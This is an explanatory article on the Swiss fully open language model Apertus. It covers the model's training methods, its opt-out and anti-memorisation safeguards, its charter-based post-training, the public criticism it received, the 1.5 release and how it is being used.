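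The learning rate sets how large each change to the weights is. Under the usual cosine schedule, it declines along a curve until the end of the run, so developers have to fix the run's length in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the rate over a short period, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. Other groups had introduced this schedule, but in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, a paper from Jaggi's laboratory, Hägele and colleagues (2024) found that it scaled as predictably as the cosine schedule.

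This flexibility let the Apertus team extend training from the planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion without changing the schedule. The final decline in the learning rate, or cooldown, began at about 13.5 trillion tokens. It followed a one-minus-square-root curve, so half of the drop came in the first quarter of the cooldown.

### What the changes gained

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the main changes one at a time in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The baseline was a standard Llama-style model with the AdamW optimizer and the SwiGLU activation function.

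| Change to the baseline | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.037 |
| No attention between unrelated documents | 2.037 |
| Warmup-stable-decay schedule | 2.033 |
| AdEMAMix | 2.002 |
| xIELU | 1.997 |

The loss is a logarithm, so the small drop from 2.037 to 1.997 lowers perplexity from about 7.7 to 7.4. At 3 billion parameters the team combined all the successful changes, and the loss fell from 1.906 to 1.843. The new model reached the baseline's final loss with 30–40% fewer tokens.

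The team then repeated the early training of OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the same data. The Apertus recipe reached the same loss with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion. This is good evidence that the recipe works on data the team had not chosen. The reduction was smaller in the larger model, and it is unknown at 70 billion parameters because nobody trained a baseline of that size.

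### Bosselut's group: INCLUDE

A model that handles 1,811 languages needs tests in more than English. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024) introduced a multiple-choice benchmark built around regional knowledge. Translating English tests is easier, but a translated question about American law reveals little about a model's knowledge of Kenya or Peru. Bosselut, who had studied knowledge in language models since COMET, was an adviser and corresponding author. Schlag was one of ten main contributors, and another 46 people supplied data.

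The version the Apertus team used covers 44 languages, and the team added a trial extension with 45 more. The team's post-training evaluations covered 94 languages in total.

Such tests don't show whether a model answers wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because its grasp of the language is too weak. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), the much larger successor, pairs every question with an English translation. If a model answers correctly in English but wrongly in Greek, the error comes from its limited Greek. The benchmark has over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, and separates widely documented facts about a place from knowledge found mainly in local sources. Leading models generally did worse on the local knowledge, which an average score on a multilingual test can hide.

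### The cost of respecting opt-outs

All three leads equally supervised a study of the project's most distinctive rule, which is to honor websites' requests not to be crawled. Websites use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay away, and since 2023 many have used it to refuse AI companies. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses if its developers comply. They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English, and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which eliminated 8% of the tokens. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version, each on 100 billion tokens.

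Across ten benchmarks, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the compliant model 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%. The compliant model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead.

The near-tie on general knowledge is weaker evidence than it looks. The compliant model leads only because of one test with two options per question, on which it scored 57.5% and the other model 52.2%, both not far above guessing. On the other nine tests, the compliant model was behind by about 0.3 points on average. On a five-option test of common sense, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Models this small know too little for such tests to detect a modest loss. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to larger models.

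They also tried adding the blocked text back late in training. After training on 1.6 trillion compliant tokens, they trained on another 100 billion, with or without blocked pages from a particular field. Medical pages, from sites such as WebMD and the JAMA Network, raised one medical score from 61.4% to 63.0% and another from 44.5% to 46.9%. News and mathematics pages made no clear difference. In a shorter run, the medical pages lowered the first score by 0.4 points and raised the second by 0.6, so the evidence for a medical gap comes mainly from the longer run. A gap is still plausible, because a few large publishers hold much of the good medical text.

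In July 2025 EPFL said the study showed virtually no loss for everyday tasks and general knowledge. That is a fair account of the main result, but it leaves out the medical gap and the size of the models.

For Apertus the team applied the same rule more widely. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed, took the top million English and the top million non-English domains, and fetched their robots.txt files as of January 2025. If a site blocked even one of the listed AI crawlers, the team removed its pages from every crawl since 2013. So if a newspaper first blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2023, the team also removed its articles from 2015, which an ordinary dataset would have kept. The team treated text from sites without a robots.txt file as usable. FineWeb-Edu shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and FineWeb-2 from 47 to 45 trillion.

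The filter works by website, so it misses copies of an article on other sites. In the study, 0.354% of the documents in the full collection shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article, and 0.267% still did after filtering. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. This probably helps explain why removing news publishers had so little effect. It also means that opting out only partly protects a publisher.

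### Goldfish loss and memorisation

A model trained on the same passage many times may learn to reproduce it, which creates copyright and privacy problems. To prevent this, the team used a version of Goldfish loss, a method Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024. This version leaves about one token in fifty out of the loss, so the model reads those tokens but never learns to predict them from that passage. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each missing token without having learned it there, and a wrong prediction leads it away from the original.

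The gaps have to fall in the same places every time a passage recurs, or the model could learn from one copy what was missing in another. The program therefore uses a number computed from the preceding 50 tokens to decide whether to leave out the next one. Yixuan Xu, who had written an earlier study of memorisation with Bosselut, Schlag and others, worked out these settings.

To test the result, Hernández-Cano and colleagues had planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, in the training data between one and 128 times. They gave the finished models the beginning of each passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original. On their measure of overlap, where 1 is a perfect copy, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times.

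Repetition could have caused these low scores. When the model always chose the most probable token, it tended to repeat itself, and repetitive text does not match the training text. The team therefore ran the test again with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The output became nearly as varied as real prose, but the scores rose only from 0.175 to 0.180. The team could not measure how much Goldfish loss contributed to the low scores, because it had no 70-billion-parameter model trained without it. It did make that comparison with models of up to 8 billion parameters, where Goldfish loss greatly reduced copying and did not lower benchmark results overall.

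The method failed on famous texts. In tests of the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, 22 of 10,672 passages had an overlap of 0.7 or more, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Many copies of these works are on the web, with different line breaks and spacing. A single different token changes the number the program computes, so the gaps fall in different places, and the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

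These 22 passages are free of copyright, but the same weakness would affect a recent text that many websites had copied with small changes, such as a republished news article. Republished articles also get past the robots.txt filter, so both safeguards can miss them.

### What went wrong

Pretraining was unusually stable, and the team could undo any major jumps in the loss. The main failure was an attempt to speed it up. About 8 trillion tokens into the smaller model's run, the team switched much of the arithmetic from 16-bit numbers to an 8-bit format called FP8, which raised each GPU's speed by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens a second. After some 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, and the team went back to an earlier state of the model and continued with 16-bit numbers. At the faster speed, those 300 billion tokens amount to roughly 9,500 GPU hours, about a thousandth of the Initiative's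 first allocation. Members of the team later made FP8 more reliable by rearranging the layers that keep numbers within a normal range.

The other problem may have done more harm. When the learning rate falls at the end of a run, the loss usually drops faster and benchmark scores jump. This happened with the 8-billion-parameter model but not with the 70-billion-parameter one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's peak rate too low. It was 0.00001, an eleventh of the smaller model's, and the larger model may not yet have learned all it could from the data when the rate began to fall. The schedule was too tight to try other peak rates at full size, so how much better the larger model could have been is unknown.

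## Public statements, criticism and Apertus 1.5, July 2025 to December 2026

The leads presented their model to the public in July 2025, the same week that a summit in Geneva brought together about 50 open-model projects. In EPFL's announcement, Schlag argued that research on the risks of AI needs fully open models, and that transparent processes make it possible to comply with regulation. Jaggi expected openness to drive innovation and attract talent. Bosselut said that the team had planned for many languages from the start and wanted other organisations to build on the model. In the English version, EPFL at first promised "fluency" in over 1,000 languages. It later changed the word to "capability", a necessary correction, since the team's post-training evaluations covered only 94 languages.

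EPFL's announcement of the Apertus release in September quoted all three again. Jaggi called the project a "blueprint" for a trustworthy, sovereign and inclusive model. Schlag said Apertus was "built for the public good", and Bosselut said it showed generative AI could be "both powerful and open". Jaggi's description was the easiest to justify, because the team had published enough code, data and intermediate versions for another group to repeat the work. Within weeks, people were disputing whether Apertus was powerful.

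### Errors, cost and bias

François Pilet, a journalist who co-founded the investigative website Gotham City, mocked the model on LinkedIn for generating the claim that Chillon Castle had begun as a fortified village in the middle of Lake Geneva. He added that the federal institutes had spent ten million francs on "a modern art performance" while tripling fees for foreign students. Herzog (2025) put the criticism to Bosselut in *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model*. Bosselut replied that the team had done "the lion's share of the work" by building and training the model, which others could now use free of charge. He also argued that AI becomes stronger as it becomes more specialised, so a hospital, for example, might train Apertus further for its own purposes.

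This reply explains the model's purpose but doesn't excuse its error about the castle, because someone who adapts Apertus for a hospital inherits its tendency to invent facts. Jaggi later answered the criticism more directly, telling the Swiss IT company ti&m that better models and tools such as web search had already reduced such errors considerably.

Pilet's cost figure may even be too low. According to Schlag's slides, the larger model used 4,096 GPUs for three months, or nearly nine million GPU hours. At an illustrative price of one franc an hour, the computing alone would be worth nearly nine million francs. That is a lot for a poor substitute for ChatGPT, but easier to defend as spending on research and training. Jaggi counts more than 100 scientific publications based on Apertus.

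In December, Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems. The ethicist Ning Wang made a broader criticism in *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). Wang said that developers optimise for performance first and turn to inclusion afterwards, when filters can treat the symptoms but rarely remove the underlying patterns. Publishing the training data lets critics look for the origin of a stereotype, but it doesn't change what a model learns from the data. The team has since accepted the general point, and its model card for the next version, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, warns that the output may contain biases from the training data.

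### Schlag's case for a Swiss model

Schlag made the fullest political argument of the three in talks in April and May 2026. In April, Schlag described current AI as undemocratic, because a few private actors hold the power, and untrustworthy, because their data practices are opaque. In May, Schlag reduced the danger to two points: whoever serves a model sees every query, and whoever trains it decides its values and refusals. Schlag argued that AI is becoming infrastructure as important as electricity, and concluded that Switzerland should invest in the ability to build, evaluate and deploy such systems itself.

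The point about queries is correct, but it only supports running models locally, which any open-weight model allows. The argument for training a model therefore depends on the point about values. But a country can avoid the cost of pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and changing its behaviour in post-training.

That option would leave the original training data unknown and make the country depend on foreign companies continuing to release their weights. If they stopped, a country without a pretraining team would have nothing new to adapt. Avoiding that dependence seems a better reason for the project than the one about queries, and it fits another of Schlag's reasons, teaching the next generation to build such models.

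In October 2026, Bosselut made a similar argument to the broadcaster RTS, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*. Without a model like Apertus, he said, "we have no control over the future of AI in this country". American companies could cut off Swiss users overnight or send their data to the US government. Both dangers are real for services such as ChatGPT and Claude, but not for model weights that someone in Switzerland has already downloaded.

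Apertus is only partly independent. It is trained on Nvidia chips, and its 2026 version uses a component from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to convert images and was trained partly on speech synthesised by Alibaba's software.

### "No memorisation" and the EU AI Act

Both sets of slides claim that Apertus 1.0 meets the EU AI Act's rules for base models, with "no illegal data" and "no memorisation". "No memorisation" is wrong as a description of the results, since the models reproduced some famous texts largely word for word in the team's own tests. Elsewhere in the same slides, Schlag wrote more accurately that the team takes steps to prevent memorisation. The later technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), says that training "suppressed verbatim memorization", which is a fair summary of the evidence.

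The claim about the EU AI Act is stronger. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger Apertus 1.5, with 70 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The main duties left are therefore the copyright policy and the data summary.

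The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a university laboratory in Dublin, gave the Apertus 1.0 summary 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, the highest marks of any it had assessed up to then. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) is more critical of the next version's summary in places, giving it only 48% for the clarity of the general information. As for the copyright policy, the robots.txt filter is a serious attempt to respect opt-outs, although it misses articles that other websites have copied. Schlag's claim is therefore plausible, but AIAL's marks are not a legal ruling.

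The project has also softened its public wording. In June 2026 its website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, said under the heading "Compliant at Scale" that the team had built the model to meet the Act's requirements. By November the heading in the Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* was "Responsible at Scale", and the passage no longer mentioned the Act.

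### The Swiss AI Charter and its judges

Jaggi's public comments are generally more cautious than Schlag's. In *Switzerland and AI* he described the abilities of AI as "jagged", superhuman in mathematics and software engineering but unreliable on some problems that people find easy. He also called for practical human oversight. He told ti&m that aligning AI with human values remains a major problem, and that individual companies "should not decide this on their own". He argued that because AI affects everyone, the values should come from broader parts of the population, after a public discussion of the risks.

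The project sets out Apertus's values in the Swiss AI Charter, the written principles it uses to judge the model's answers in post-training. According to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*, the charter draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. By July 2026 the project had renamed it the Apertus Charter.

Schlag's slides state that the team trains the model's behaviour without direct human feedback. Several open-weight models from other developers act as judges instead. In outline, the process works like this:

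1. Models write several answers to the same prompt.
2. The judges score each answer against written criteria.
3. The team pairs answers with high scores and answers with low ones.
4. Training makes Apertus more likely to write the better answer of each pair and less likely to write the worse one. This step is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

If a user asks how to vote in a referendum on nuclear power, one answer might explain the arguments on both sides and another might recommend voting yes. A judge that applies the principle of neutrality should rate the first answer higher, and training on thousands of such pairs should make Apertus more likely to answer that way.

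The obvious objection is that the developers wrote the charter and chose the judges. Schlag acknowledges as much in his slides, where he calls the charter "our current view" of how models ought to behave. A few academics don't represent the population more broadly than a company's staff does. The choice of judges is also in tension with Schlag's argument about sovereignty. If whoever trains a model decides its values, the developers of the judges also have some influence on Apertus's values. Using several judges makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't correct biases they share.

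Xu and colleagues respond with openness, counting "open values" as part of a fully open model. They have published the charter, the scored answers and the resulting pairs, so anyone who disagrees can see which answers the judges preferred and repeat the training with other principles or judges. This is an advantage over companies that keep their preference data secret. But it mainly helps people with the skills and computers to train a model, and being able to object to a finished charter gives people much less influence than helping to write it. By Jaggi's own standard, the charter still needs public discussion.

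In September 2026 the team announced a partnership with Proton, the Swiss company known for encrypted email. Netzwoche reported in *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) that users of Proton's assistant Lumo can volunteer feedback, which the researchers will use to improve Apertus.

### Apertus 1.5

On 24 July 2026 the Initiative released Apertus 1.5, which extends the first models. The team pretrained the 8-billion-parameter model on another 4 trillion tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion, and repeated post-training with an improved method. The models can now process images and speech and read up to 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. They also have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering.

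The team added images without changing the network by turning them into tokens. A separate program divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each with the closest of 131,072 standard patterns, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. Another program turns each second of sound into 40 tokens. Apertus processes image and sound tokens the same way it processes text, but it produces only text. Because the team did the conversion in advance, training ran about as fast as with text alone.

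An earlier version of the image program used squares of 8 by 8 pixels, which preserved more detail but needed four times as many tokens. The larger squares that replaced them did the most damage to charts, medical images and documents, where small marks matter. Still, Xu and colleagues report that, among its image tasks, Apertus 1.5 does best at understanding documents, while specialised models remain ahead on general perception.

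The new models beat their predecessors on nearly every benchmark, and thinking mode raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The smaller model led fully open models in its class on knowledge, culture and following instructions. On following instructions, it also beat all the open-weight models in the comparison. The report makes no such claim for the larger model.

The team also released the larger model without self-distillation policy optimisation, a stage of post-training devoted to the charter. The smaller model went through this stage after DPO. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) promised stronger adherence to the charter without distinguishing between the two models.

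### Tests in Zurich

Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives a useful test outside the laboratory. Liip, a digital agency, runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich from official documents. One version uses an OpenAI model and another uses Apertus. Its software automatically scored answers to real users before and after both versions changed models:

| Model | Acceptable answers | Good answers | Faithfulness to sources |
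|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 91.5% | 40.2% | 0.53 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 87.1% | 59.2% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.7% | 70.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.1% | 86.6% | 0.84 |

Apertus 1.5 gave many more good answers but slightly fewer acceptable ones, apparently because it now refuses more often when the documents don't contain the answer. For a city's chatbot, refusing is better than giving a wrong answer. When asked for the mayor's name, Apertus 1.5 replied that the information was missing, while Luna named Raphael Golta.

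The comparison is not quite fair to Apertus, because its version used a weaker search program and received half as much text from the documents. In one test, Apertus scored six out of six when asked in German how old Zurich was, but two out of six in English, probably because the search program found the wrong documents for the English question. But Luna is the smallest model in its family, and Liip paid about four times as much per token for Apertus. By September, Liip had not yet used Apertus in a client project.

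### How far behind?

Jaggi told ti&m that open-weight models were a few months behind the best commercial ones, and fully open models a few months behind the open-weight ones. But in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino AI company that works extensively with Apertus, estimated that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared.

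Jaggi spoke of fully open models as a group in 2026, and Magnolfi of one model in September 2025. For Apertus, Magnolfi's estimate is more convincing. Schlag's own slides support it, since he describes Apertus 1.0 there as "comparable and competitive" with Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, 17 months before Apertus, and they were not the best American models even then. Model size is also evidence against Jaggi's estimate. Apertus 1.5 has at most 70 billion parameters, while the open-weight Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in the same month, has 2.8 trillion.

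Apertus lags even among models of similar size. Swissinfo noted that the team's own benchmarks put the 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight rivals, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The project's website still calls Apertus competitive with top open models of equivalent scale, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". At the July release, Schlag said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is a sensible aim, though his May slides had promised to narrow the gap with the leading open-weight models.

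### Who uses Apertus

Apertus has done best where languages and confidentiality matter more than reasoning. Officials in the canton of Ticino use a version adapted to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. The canton's migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that the company often prefers Apertus to other models for translation between Switzerland's national languages. "We're not doing charity," he said. Artificialy sells such services and so has an interest in praising them, though it could have chosen another model.

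Apertus's Romansh, a language only a small minority in Switzerland speaks, has improved too. *Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* (2026) reported that Lia Rumantscha, the language's umbrella organisation, saw clear progress and that the organisation's own translation system had contributed to it.

AI Singapore, a national research programme, independently adapted Apertus for its SEA-LION family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data a model has learned from, and that few models allow this. He also said that full openness rules out some data, which reduces performance. Apertus was one of several models the programme adapted, so SEA-LION is evidence both for the value of full openness and for the cheaper approach of building on other people's models.

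Apertus is one of the foundation models in MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical language models that EPFL presented in June 2026. Bosselut and Jaggi's earlier Meditron-70B was built on Llama-2. With Apertus, researchers can now examine the general training data as well as the medical texts.

Downloads rose from 1.8 million at the end of 2025 to four million by September 2026 and six million by late October. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one organisation can download a model many times without ever putting it into service. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, told Swissinfo that there were at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions. The true numbers are probably higher, because anyone may copy the model and nobody can count all its users.

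### Waiting for Apertus 2.0

In his May 2026 slides, Schlag promised Apertus 2.0 "later this year", up to ten times larger than the first version and with the same deployment costs. Jaggi also expected a new foundation model towards the end of the year. He said it would be a mixture of experts, a network with many alternative parts that sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

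It still needs more memory, however. At two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes and 700 billion take up 1,400. A large cloud provider can spread the hardware cost over many users, but a canton or newsroom that runs the model itself may not be able to. Schlag also planned to train small models to imitate the large one, and these would probably suit such users better.

In July Public AI still expected Apertus 2 in "months, not years", but by September the official roadmap gave 2027, according to Swissinfo. On 20 November 2026 the project's website still listed Apertus 1.5 as the latest release. The technical report published in October again names Bosselut, Jaggi and Schlag as the leads.
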